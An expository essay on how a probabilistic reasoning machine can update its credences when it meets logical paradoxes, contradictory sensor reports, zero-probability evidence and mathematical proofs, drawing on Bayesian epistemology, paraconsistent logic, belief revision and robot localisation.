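# Can a Reasoning Machine Update Its Probabilities When It Meets a Logical Paradox?

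## What updating is and how a paradox could disturb it

Probability theory offers a method for reasoning under uncertainty. A reasoner gives every claim a number from 0 to 1 and changes the numbers by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. A machine can follow this method and use the numbers to choose its actions. The question is whether it can keep doing so when it meets a logical paradox. In popular fiction it cannot. Someone tells the computer "this sentence is false", and the computer says the input does not compute, then halts or burns out.

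At least one real machine flipped rapidly between true and false when given certain paradoxes, Gardner reports in *Logic Machines and Diagrams*. In 1947 Theodore Kalin and William Burkhart, two Harvard undergraduates taking a logic course with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, spent $150 on a device to do their homework, according to Futility Closet's *Working Smarter* (2019). The device ran through the true-false combinations of up to twelve terms and lit a yellow bulb whenever a combination fitted the premises. Kalin said it made "a hell of a racket" on his example, which he guessed was a version of Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

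The Kalin-Burkhart machine could give only two verdicts, with nothing in between. A machine that works with probabilities can use any value from 0 to 1, so one might hope that it would assign the paradox a probability of one half and continue. Whether it can depends on what the rules of probability require.

### Credences and conditionalisation

The number that a reasoner gives to a claim is its credence. A credence of 1 is certainty that the claim is true, and a credence of 0 is certainty that it is false. Philosophers often attach credences to propositions, meaning whatever it is that sentences express, but sentences themselves are the more convenient choice here, because a paradox like the liar depends on how a particular sentence refers. Writing P(A) for the credence in sentence A, the usual axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them, are these:

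- P(A) is never less than 0.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, a sentence that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

Credences that obey the probability axioms are called coherent. The axioms imply that P(not A) = 1 − P(A), because "A or not A" is a tautology and A and not A can't both be true. They also imply that logically equivalent sentences get equal credences.

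The axioms govern credences at a single moment. The standard rule for changing credences over time is conditionalisation. An agent who learns E and nothing else sets its new credence in a hypothesis H to the old P(H and E) divided by the old P(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats the axioms and this rule as the two parts of the formal apparatus of Bayesian reasoning.

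Suppose a machine monitors a pipe, and its credence that the pipe is leaking on any given day is 0.02. Its sensor sounds an alarm on 95% of days with a leak and 5% of days without one. This morning the alarm sounds. Out of 10,000 days, about 200 would have a leak, and the alarm would sound on 190 of them. It would also sound on 490 of the 9,800 days without a leak. So P(leak and alarm) is 0.019, P(alarm) is 0.068, and the new credence in a leak is 0.019 / 0.068, or about 0.28. This is fourteen times the old credence, but a leak is still less likely than not, because leaks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones. If a second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's, also sounded, the credence would rise to about 0.88.

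In effect, the rule discards every possibility in which the evidence is false and rescales the remaining credences so that they add up to 1. If the old credence in the evidence was 0, there is nothing left to rescale, and the formula gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero.

### From credences to actions and bets

To act on its credences, the machine also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by the credence in that outcome. Suppose shutting off the pipe has a utility of −10 whether or not there is a leak, and leaving it open has a utility of 0 if the pipe is sound and −100 if it leaks. Before the alarm, leaving it open has an expected utility of −2 and shutting it off has −10, so the machine leaves it open. After the first alarm,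 the expected utilities are −28 and −10, so the machine shuts it off. The utility-maximising controller is the part of the machine that compares the expected utilities and chooses the action with the highest one.

The best-known argument for the axioms relies on the same link between credence and action. Imagine a machine with credence 0.6 that the pipe will leak this year and credence 0.5 that it will not. Exactly one of these will happen, so by the axioms the two credences should add up to 1. A bookmaker sells the machine one ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the pipe leaks, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it does not. Both prices are fair by the machine's credences, but the machine has paid $1.10 and will collect exactly $1 whether or not the pipe leaks. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the reasoner's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. If the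 credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could guarantee the machine a loss by buying the tickets from it instead.

The example illustrates a general theorem that anyone whose betting prices break the axioms is open to some Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, roughly that nobody whose prices obey the axioms is open to one.

How much this argument establishes is disputed. A machine can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that incoherent credences also make sure gains possible, if someone takes the other side of the bets. But Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and these objections are much weaker against that reading. Here, the two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the machine values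 them separately at a total of $1.10. If each price is cut by one cent, each ticket has a positive expected value by the machine's credences, so a controller that considers the offers one at a time will buy both and lose eight cents.

### Jaynes's robot

The physicist Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, reached the same rules without any betting. He imagined a robot whose designers could build its brain however they liked, and asked what they would want from it. The robot should represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers. Its reasoning should agree in direction with common sense, so that, for instance, evidence that makes a claim more plausible makes its denial less plausible. It should also be consistent, by which he meant that different routes to a conclusion give the same result, that the robot ignores none of its relevant evidence, and that it assigns equal plausibilities wherever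 its state of knowledge is the same. Jaynes argued that only one set of rules meets all these conditions, and in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* he described them as "simply the equations of probability theory".

The robot doesn't need arms or legs. Jaynes remarked that, in a sense, it already exists, because computers carry out almost every nontrivial probability calculation, and whoever programs one is designing part of a robot's brain. A language model that attaches probabilities to claims would count as a robot in this sense if it revised those probabilities by a rule, even a bad one.

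Jaynes uses two restrictions to keep paradoxes away from his robot, so that it doesn't have to reason about them. First, the robot considers only propositions that have an unambiguous meaning and must be either true or false. "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" qualifies, even though people may never be able to check it, but a judgement about whose music is better does not. Second, Jaynes declined to define the plausibility of anything given premises that contradict each other, because "there could be no 'correct' answer".

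The standard theory also assumes that such a robot is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Jaynes's opening chapter does not use the term, but Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, explains how the axioms lead to this assumption. They require credence 1 in every logical truth, and at least as much credence in a claim's consequences as in the claim. His example is a first-year student working out the truth table for Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). The formula is a tautology, so a credence of 0.9 in it is incoherent, yet a student who has filled in two rows of the table and is not quite sure seems reasonable.

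A machine can instantly determine whether a formula with two letters is a logical truth, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no mechanical procedure can do this for every sentence in logic. Logical omniscience is therefore an idealisation that no program fully attains, however fast the hardware. The idealisation is still useful, because if an omniscient robot has difficulty with a paradox, slow or careless deduction cannot be the cause.

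### The liar sentence

Norton's *Paradoxes* defines a paradox as an argument that moves quickly from innocent-looking assumptions, by steps that look acceptable, to an absurd or impossible conclusion. In one of his examples, a robot on a space station, HAL, repairs exactly those robots that do not repair themselves. If HAL repairs itself, it is not one of the robots it repairs, and if it does not repair itself, it is one of them. This puzzle is easy to resolve, because no such robot can exist. The liar sentence is harder to dismiss, because anyone can write it down.

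Let L be the name of the sentence "L is false". Assume that every sentence is either true or false and never both. Assume also that putting a sentence forward and calling it true come to the same thing: "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and so on for every other sentence. Then:

1. Suppose L is true. L is the sentence "L is false", so if it is true, L is false.
2. Suppose L is false. Then the sentence "L is false" is correct. But that sentence is L, so L is true.
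3. One of the two suppositions must hold, and each makes L both true and false, which the first assumption rules out.

Giving up the first assumption and holding that L is neither true nor false resolves the paradox for this wording, but not for the closely related sentence "this sentence is not true", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) uses to introduce the subject. If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true. But that is just what the sentence means, so it is also true.

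A coherent robot cannot justify a credence of 0.5 in the liar sentence L by treating L as equivalent to its own denial. The argument for 0.5 is that steps 1 and 2 make the two equivalent, and equivalent sentences get equal credences, so P(L) = 1 − P(L) and P(L) = 0.5. This works only if the robot is certain of "L if and only if not L", but that is a contradiction in ordinary logic, so a coherent robot must give it credence 0. Some logics do allow a sentence to be half true, and there 0.5 makes sense as a degree of truth. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads instead expresses uncertainty between two definite outcomes, and the liar sentence has no definite outcome to be uncertain about.

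### How a formal language refers to itself

Leaving the words "this sentence" out of the machine's language would not be enough to protect it, because Quine showed that a sentence can call itself false without them. His example is a phrase preceded by its own quotation, and a slightly simpler version of it runs: "Makes a false sentence when written after its own quotation" makes a false sentence when written after its own quotation. The sentence states that writing the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces a false sentence. Doing so produces that very sentence, so the sentence attributes falsehood to itself.

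MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* uses Quine's sentence to introduce the logician Kurt Gödel's method of achieving self-reference with numbers. Gödel gave each symbol of the language a code number and combined the codes so that every formula had its own number. Claims about formulas, such as the claim that one formula is the last line of a proof, then become claims about numbers, which a language can express if it can express enough arithmetic.

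We can now build a sentence that refers to itself. Some formulas have a blank where a number can go. The diagonal of such a formula is the sentence we get by filling the blank with the formula's own code number. For any property B that the language can express, the formula "the diagonal of formula number __ has property B" has a code number too, say m. Filling its blank with m gives the sentence "the diagonal of formula number m has property B". This sentence is the diagonal of formula m, because we got it by filling the blank in formula m with m. So it is true exactly when it has property B.

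*Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* stresses that the sentence refers to itself by description rather than by name. The tallest person in a room would do the same by saying that the tallest person in the room was hungry. This kind of self-reference requires only very minimal mathematical resources, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Liar Paradox*. A designer who wants a machine that can reason about ordinary arithmetic therefore cannot keep self-reference out by restricting the machine's vocabulary.

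The result of the trick depends on the property B. If B is "has no proof in this system", the result is Gödel's sentence, which is not a paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains that a system that proves the sentence is inconsistent, and a system that does not prove it is incomplete, because the sentence is then true but unproved. If B could be "is false", the result would be the liar sentence, and arithmetic would contradict itself. The logician Alfred Tarski concluded that no formula of arithmetic can express truth for the sentences of arithmetic. The ordinary liar therefore cannot be written in a purely arithmetical language.

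### Four different troubles

A robot that hears someone utter the liar sentence has at first learned only that someone uttered it. It can assign that event a probability and conditionalise on it as it would on any other. For example, it may become more confident that the speaker is a logician or is trying to disable it. Updating becomes difficult in four other situations, which people easily confuse.

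Contradictory input is the plainest way a paradox could disturb updating. For example, one gauge indicates that the pressure is above the limit, another indicates that it is not, and the machine is programmed to accept every reading as certain. The machine must then conditionalise on a contradiction, which every coherent reasoner gives credence 0.

A machine can also receive consistent evidence to which it had assigned probability zero. Its designers may have told it that a valve is always either open or shut, and one day the camera shows that the valve is missing. Updating would require dividing by zero, as with the two gauges, but here the fault lies in the machine's earlier credences. A machine that had given a missing valve even a small probability could have updated normally.

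New mathematics causes a different problem, because conditionalisation as it stands does not explain how a proof should change a machine's credences. An omniscient robot learns nothing from a proof, since it already gave the theorem credence 1. But a real machine is often unsure of something that logic has already settled, which is called logical uncertainty.

The remaining trouble concerns sentences about the machine's own credences. The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave an early example of a similar sentence, "You do not believe this sentence", which is false if you believe it and true if you do not. Tarski's result doesn't rule out such sentences. If a program computes the machine's credences, then "the machine gives sentence number n a credence below one half" is a claim about numbers that arithmetic can express. The diagonal trick then yields a sentence that is true exactly when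 the machine's credence in it is below one half. This is the only one of the four troubles that is a paradox of self-reference, because the machine's credence is part of what makes the sentence true or false. The faulty gauges, the missing valve and the surprising theorem don't depend on what the machine thinks of them.

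## Contradictory information and evidence the machine had ruled out

A machine that accepts the readings of two disagreeing gauges as certain has stored a contradiction. The damage is easiest to see in a machine without credences, which only keeps a list of sentences it treats as true and derives further sentences from them by classical logic. If the list contains a contradiction, the machine can derive every sentence in its language.

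### Why a contradiction entails everything

Suppose the list contains both "the pressure is above the limit" and "the pressure is not above the limit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives a short argument, due to the logician C. I. Lewis, that leads from such a pair to any sentence at all, for example that the building is on fire:

1. The pressure is above the limit. (The list contains this.)
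2. The pressure is above the limit or the building is on fire. (This follows from line 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either part is true.)
3. The pressure is not above the limit. (The list contains this too.)
4. The building is on fire. (By line 2 at least one of the two claims is true, and by line 3 it is not the claim about the pressure.)

The same argument also yields "the building is not on fire". Logicians call this explosion, and they call the step to line 4 disjunctive syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the argument to William of Soissons, who lived in the twelfth century, long before Lewis. Explosion also follows directly from the classical definition of validity. An argument is valid if no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. No situation makes contradictory premises true, so every argument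 from them is valid.

People do not treat a contradiction as proof of everything. The philosopher Mark Colyvan pointed out that nobody had claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open, by arguing that Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself and therefore the hypothesis is true. But many theorem provers answer a query by adding its denial to the stored sentences and searching for a contradiction. If the stored sentences already contradict each other, a thorough search will always find a contradiction, and the program will answer yes to every query.

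Contradictions get into databases through typing errors and the merging of several sources. Cleaning the data first only partly solves the problem, because no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood.

### Belnap's four values

The logician Nuel Belnap proposed a different remedy in "How a Computer Should Think" (1977). His computer records what its sources have reported about a sentence, whether or not those reports are correct. It labels the sentence "true" if there are only reports in favour, "false" if there are only reports against, "both" if there are reports on both sides, and "neither" if there are no reports.

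Kreinovich (2013), in *"Hidden" contradictions*, gives the example of a database with a plane leaving at 12:00 and, because of a typo, the same plane leaving at 12:01. With some invented entries added, part of the database might look like this:

| Sentence | Reports for | Reports against | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight leaves at 12:00 | yes | yes | both |
| The flight leaves from gate 4 | yes | no | true |
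| The flight is full | no | yes | false |
| The flight serves lunch | no | no | neither |

The two middle columns determine the values of longer sentences. Negating a sentence swaps its entries in those columns. "A and B" has support if both A and B have support, and opposition if either has opposition. "A or B" has support if either part has support, and opposition only if both parts have opposition.

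An inference is valid in this logic if support for all the premises guarantees support for the conclusion. Disjunctive syllogism fails this test. "The flight leaves at 12:00 or the flight is full" has support because its first half does, and the typo supports "The flight does not leave at 12:00", but "the flight is full" has no support. Lewis's argument therefore fails at line 4, and the typo affects questions about the departure time but not about the gate. A logic in which contradictions do not entail everything is called paraconsistent.

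Losing disjunctive syllogism is a drawback, because the rule is useful. A technician who knows that either the pump or the valve has failed, and who finds the pump in order, uses it to conclude that the valve has failed. Belnap's computer can't generally draw that conclusion. The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa and his successors recovered many of the lost inferences by letting the machine mark some sentences as consistent and use the classical rule on those.

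Missing information also gives odd results. "The flight leaves at 12:00 and serves lunch" comes out simply false, because there is a report against the departure time and no report in favour of lunch. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, avoids this by reading a missing value as "not known yet". The combined sentence is then also "not known yet", since the computer may still find out about lunch. Basu adds a fifth value for things the computer can never know.

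Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a version of Belnap's computer with a language model as its source. The program asks the model whether it can verify a claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. On two sets of factual questions, asking both questions improved macro-F1, a standard accuracy score, by about 6 percentage points over asking a single question, although the system abstained when the model's answers were inconsistent or uncertain. The researchers also ran the reasoner on a medication database with 228 stored and 712 inferred statements. It found 92 contradictions, including inferences that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe in asthma, and none of them spread to the rest of the database.

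A machine using Belnap's four-valued logic can detect a contradiction but can't resolve it by logic alone. Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, explains that the values have two orderings, one from false to true and one from less information to more. The information ordering has "neither" at the bottom and "both" at the top. New reports can only move a sentence up that ordering, so the departure time will keep the value "both" until someone deletes an entry. The logic has no rule for choosing which entry to delete.

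### Deciding what to give up

Belief revision theory addresses exactly that choice. Its standard version is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the problem with a database containing four sentences:

- All European swans are white.
- The bird caught in the trap is a swan.
- The bird caught in the trap comes from Sweden.
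- Sweden is part of Europe.

Together they imply that the bird is white. AGM represents a machine's beliefs as a belief set, which contains every logical consequence of its members, so this one includes "the bird is white". The theory distinguishes three kinds of change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

Expansion adds a sentence to the machine's beliefs and removes nothing. If the machine learns that the bird has a ring on its leg, it adds this sentence and everything that follows from combining it with the old beliefs.

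Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing. If the machine comes to doubt that the bird is white, it has to delete that sentence and at least one of the other four, because those four together imply it.

Revision adds a sentence while keeping the beliefs consistent. Suppose the machine believes the bird is white and then learns that it is black. Expansion alone would leave the machine believing both, and by explosion its belief set would then contain every sentence. The machine must instead contract by "the bird is white" and then expand by "the bird is black".

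Logic alone does not determine which of the four sentences to drop. Testa (2024) observes that giving up the belief that Sweden is in Europe would be irrational when the machine could give up the generalisation about swans. AGM theorists represent such preferences by ranking beliefs by how readily the machine should give them up, and the designer has to supply this ranking.

AGM does not handle the two conflicting gauges well. A standard revision always accepts the new sentence. If the machine receives a report that the pressure is above the limit and then a report that it is not, it ends up believing the later report, even if the earlier one came from a much better gauge. If both readings arrive as one contradictory sentence, the machine must accept that sentence and therefore every other sentence. Koji Tanaka and others have therefore developed versions of belief revision based on paraconsistent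 logic, in which a machine can hold inconsistent beliefs for a while without believing everything.

A machine can choose more sensibly if it records where its beliefs came from, as programs called truth maintenance systems do. An assumption-based truth maintenance system labels each belief with the assumptions behind it. The label for "the bird is white" lists the four original sentences, and the label for "the bird is black" lists the camera that photographed the bird. When the two beliefs conflict, the program combines their labels and concludes that at least one of the five assumptions is wrong. It then avoids relying on all five together.

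If the program later drops the assumption that the bird is a swan, it also withdraws every conclusion that depended on it, such as a prediction that the bird will be heavy, unless it has derived that conclusion another way. Labels also limit the effects of explosion. In Lewis's argument, "the building is on fire" would depend on both gauge readings. The program has already recorded that these cannot both be right, so it discards the conclusion. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* traces this use of labels to a 1976 report by Stuart Shapiro and Mitchell Wand, who took the bookkeeping from relevance logic, a kind of logic in which premises must actually contribute to a conclusion. The labels narrow the suspects to five, but the program still needs another reason for choosing among them.

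In *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026) bring changes of belief into paraconsistent logic. Ordinary logics of public announcement represent a machine's uncertainty by a set of possible states. An announcement eliminates the states in which it is not true, so announcing A and then "not A" can eliminate them all. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch start instead from a logic with a middle value for sentences that are both true and false. A state in which A has the middle value is compatible with both announcements. They are mainly interested in provisional contradictions, which arise from faulty instruments or simple mistakes and can later disappear. Their most expressive logic can also represent changes in the facts, which they use to model recovery from lies and errors. They proved that this logic's rules of proof derive exactly the valid sentences, and that an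 algorithm can decide which sentences are satisfiable. The logic describes how a contradiction arises and disappears, but it has no measure of how much to trust each source.

### How probability weighs clashing reports

Probability theory has such a measure. Suppose a machine has credence 0.5 in a claim. A source that is right 90% of the time reports that the claim is true, and a source that is right 80% of the time reports that it is false. Assume that each source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, and that their errors are independent.

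If the claim is true, the probability of getting these two reports is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Since the machine started with equal credence in both possibilities, the new odds for the claim are 18 to 8, or 9 to 4, and the new credence is 9/13, or about 0.69. The order of the reports makes no difference, whereas in AGM the machine would accept the later report.

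The machine takes as given only that the sources made their reports, not that the reports are true, so no contradiction enters the calculation. Two sources of this quality will disagree 26% of the time, so a disagreement between them is not surprising.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose the better source makes mistakes only when the worse source also does, perhaps because fog affects both cameras but glare affects only the worse one. Their reliabilities are still 90% and 80%, but the better source is now never wrong when the two disagree, so the credence should rise to 1. At the other extreme, if they never make mistakes on the same occasion, the odds are 2 to 1 and the credence is about 0.67. A designer therefore can't determine how the machine should respond from the two reliabilities alone.

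A disagreement between sources is also evidence about their reliability. Suppose the machine is certain that one gauge works and has credence 0.05 that a second is broken. A working gauge is right 90% of the time and a broken one is right half the time. Two working gauges would disagree 18% of the time, and a working gauge and a broken one would disagree 50% of the time. After one disagreement, the machine's credence that the second gauge is broken rises from 0.05 to about 0.13. After several, it would be worth sending someone to check. A truth maintenance system can also list the sources that might be at fault, but it can't compare them in this way without adding probabilities.

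Belnap's values do distinguish conflicting reports from no reports, which a single credence does not. If two equally reliable sources disagree, their reports cancel and the machine returns to its original credence of 0.5, as if it had heard neither. It can tell these cases apart only from its other credences, such as its confidence in the sources.

### Accepting a sentence outright

A machine with credences might seem able to keep a list of accepted sentences too, made up of every sentence whose credence is above some high threshold. Robots do something similar. Post (2023), in *Probabilistic robotic logic programming with hybrid Boolean and Bayesian inference*, describes how a robot typically interprets its sensors probabilistically, turns the result into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, and discards the probabilities. The rest of the program uses only the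 decision.

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that a rule of this kind can produce inconsistent beliefs from coherent credences. Take a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and a machine that accepts every sentence with a credence of at least 0.99. Its credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so it accepts that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. It also accepts that one ticket will win, and these 101 sentences cannot all be true.

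The machine's credences are correct, including its credence of 0 that every ticket will lose. The problem comes from combining accepted sentences as if they were certain, when the small doubts about them add up. Raising the threshold does not help, because any threshold below 1 fails in a large enough lottery.

The preface paradox, which Makinson published in 1965, arises when an author believes each statement in a book but also believes that the book contains an error. The mathematician Raymond Wilder, for example, apologised in the preface of a textbook for the errors it must contain, although he presumably believed each statement in it. A machine with a large database is in the same position. If it has 300 independent entries and a credence of 0.99 in each, its credence that they are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. It should therefore be about 95% confident that the database contains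 at least one error.

Kyburg's response was to give up the principle that anyone who reasonably accepts both A and B may also accept "A and B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that it is never reasonable to believe a contradiction, but it can be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that cannot all be true. A person may be able to tolerate such a set, but it is awkward for a machine with a theorem prover, because the prover combines premises automatically and will find the inconsistency.

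Preservationists, a school of paraconsistent logicians, would let the prover draw conclusions only from consistent subsets of the accepted sentences. This restriction is still too weak for the lottery. The sentences "ticket 1 will lose" through "ticket 99 will lose" are consistent with "one ticket will win", and together they imply that ticket 100 will win, a conclusion in which the machine has a credence of 0.01.

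Credences provide a better safeguard. The uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus its credence. The axioms imply that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If an argument has three premises with credence 0.99 each, its conclusion must therefore have a credence of at least 0.97. With 99 such premises, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.01. A machine can use accepted sentences as shorthand in short arguments, provided that it goes back to the credences for long ones. The utility-maximising controller does not need the list, since it calculates expected utilities from credences.

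### When the evidence had probability zero

Even a threshold of exactly 1 fails for a lottery with infinitely many tickets. A spinner, for example, might be able to stop at any point on a circle, with no point favoured. The machine's credence that it will stop at any particular point is 0, so for each point, the machine would accept that the spinner will not stop there. Yet the spinner will stop somewhere, and if the machine could observe exactly where, it would have to conditionalise on something to which it had given credence 0. Since "H and E" cannot be more probable than E, the formula would then be 0/0, which has no value.

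A related problem arises when the evidence had a positive probability but the correct explanation of it did not. Bayes's theorem, which follows from the rule, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. If the old odds are 0, multiplying them by even a billion still gives 0. This is the position of the machine whose designers told it that a valve is always open or shut, when the valve is in fact missing. Suppose its camera shows a missing valve in 99% of images when the valve is missing and in 1% when it is there, with independent errors. Each image of a missing valve multiplies the odds by 99. A machine that began with credence one in a million would reach about 0.49 after three such images and about 0.99 after four. A machine that began with 0 would still be at 0 after a thousand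 such images, and would have to conclude that its camera had made a thousand mistakes in a row.

### Never saying never

The obvious remedy is to give credence 0 only to contradictions and some positive credence to every other claim. Philosophers call this regularity. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar policy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

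Regularity is good advice for the valve, but a machine cannot follow it everywhere. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so all the possibilities with positive credence can be arranged in a single list. A circle has too many points to list this way, so nearly all of them must get credence 0. Some philosophers have proposed using infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Infinitesimals raise other difficulties, and an ordinary computer doesn't need them here because its instruments distinguish only finitely many readings. It can register only that the spinner stopped within some small interval, and that interval can have positive credence.

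Conditionalisation also destroys regularity. When a machine learns E, its credence in "not E" drops to 0 and stays there. If E was a mistake, further conditionalising can never correct it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule that can raise the credence in E to, say, 0.99 instead of 1, and leaves the credences conditional on E and on "not E" unchanged. The machine can also guard against such mistakes by conditionalising on "the sensor reported E" and keeping E itself uncertain, as in the example of the clashing sources.

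Rounding can also turn a very small credence into zero. The smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. A program that multiplies a credence by 0.01 for each of 200 unfavourable readings will store the result as exactly 0, and no later evidence can raise it. Programmers usually avoid this by storing the logarithms of probabilities.

A machine can give even a small credence only to a possibility it can represent. If its language cannot express that a valve is missing, its designers can include a hypothesis such as "something else is going on". But it is hard to say what readings such a vague hypothesis predicts, and without predictions it has no likelihood ratio.

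### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi treated P(H given E) as basic and stated axioms for it directly, instead of defining it in the usual way as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. The ratio formula still holds whenever P(E) is positive, but P(H given E) can also have a value when P(E) is 0. For example, a machine can have a credence of 0.5 that the spinner stopped at the top, given that it stopped at either the top or the bottom. A machine also needs such values to evaluate an action that it is certain it will not take.

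Designers can implement this by giving the machine a sequence of probability assignments. The machine uses the first one that gives the evidence a positive probability. The first assignment might allow only open and shut valves, and the second might allow missing and broken ones. This resembles AGM's ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the machine should be to give them up, and it has the same limitation. The axioms ensure that the backup assignments fit together, but they do not determine what the assignments should be, so the designers still have to anticipate the surprise, at least roughly.

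The approach also fails to make sense of a real contradiction. On Popper's axioms, every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction, which is the probabilistic form of explosion. Rényi excluded contradictions from the permitted conditions, so probabilities given a contradiction do not exist. Neither version helps the machine that treats its two gauges as infallible, and the only good solution is to stop treating them that way.

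### The kidnapped robot

The problem of ruled-out evidence arises in practice for mobile robots. A robot that tracks its position on a map updates its credences whenever it moves or takes a sensor reading, and after a while it may be almost certain where it is. If someone then picks it up and puts it down elsewhere without giving it any information about the move, the robot has what roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem. Wheeled robots are rarely moved this way, but the test shows whether a robot can recover after becoming almost certain of the wrong position.

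Suppose the map has 100 locations, and the robot is certain that it is near location 3. Someone carries it to location 80, where its camera sees a red door. There is no red door near location 3. If the robot's sensor model assigns probability 0 to detecting a red door where there is none, then the reading has probability 0 under the robot's current beliefs, and the robot cannot update.

The usual precaution is an error floor, a small minimum probability, say 0.01, that the sensor model gives every reading at every location to allow for reflections, people walking past or electrical faults. The update then works because no reading has probability zero. The floor also limits how much one reading can change the robot's probabilities. If the camera reports a red door with probability 0.9 when there is one, the likelihood ratio is at most 0.9/0.01, or 90. A higher floor would make the robot more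 tolerant of faults but slower to learn.

Even with the error floor, the robot can't learn that it is at location 80 if it gave that location credence 0. The credence stays at 0 after the update, and the robot treats the red door as a sensor error. This happens easily in a particle filter, a common method that represents the robot's credences by a limited number of guesses about its position. If there are 1,000 guesses and all are near location 3, none is at location 80, so the update can't raise that location's credence.

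The standard solution, which Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox describe in their textbook *Probabilistic Robotics*, is to keep adding some random guesses. If the program replaces 50 of the 1,000 guesses with random ones at each step, each step has about a 40% chance of putting at least one guess on location 80. The program weights each guess by how well it predicts the reading, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. A single guess at location 80 would have 90 times the weight of each of the others, so it would on average become about 83 guesses after one reading of the red door and about 890 after two.

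When nobody has moved the robot, the random guesses waste computation, and in a building with several similar corridors some of them may fit the readings by accident. More refined versions therefore add random guesses only when the robot has predicted its recent readings less accurately than it usually does.

Adding random guesses can be described as conditionalisation by a robot with a better model of how it moves, even though it seems to violate conditionalisation by raising the credence of positions that had been at 0. If the robot's model includes a small chance at every step that someone will carry it to a random place, no location ever has credence 0, and the guesses roughly represent that chance. The robot recovers because its designers allowed for kidnapping in advance, but it would still be lost if someone carried it off the map.

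## Updating on a mathematical proof

The kidnapped robot can recover by looking around, but a machine that is uncertain about a distant digit of π can only calculate it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that runs a known program. An observer may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input. The observer may also know the input but not have worked out the result, which might depend on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Conditionalisation handles uncertainty about the coin, but uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which the standard theory does not allow for.

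### Why an omniscient robot learns nothing from a proof

A logically omniscient robot that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must already be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Conditionalising on a theorem T therefore leaves its credence in any hypothesis H where it was:

P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Mathematicians learn from theorems. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two. The axioms do not determine how much they should raise it.

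The usual Dutch book argument is just as demanding. The student with a credence of 0.9 in Peirce's law would sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is a tautology. Anyone who has finished the truth table can buy the ticket and make a certain profit of ten cents. To rule out every sure loss of this kind, the student would have to be certain of every tautology.

### Old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the same calculation creates a problem for ordinary science, known as the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the extra motion, and physicists count the motion as strong support for the theory. But the motion already had a credence of 1, or very nearly, so conditionalising on it could hardly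 raise the credence of relativity.

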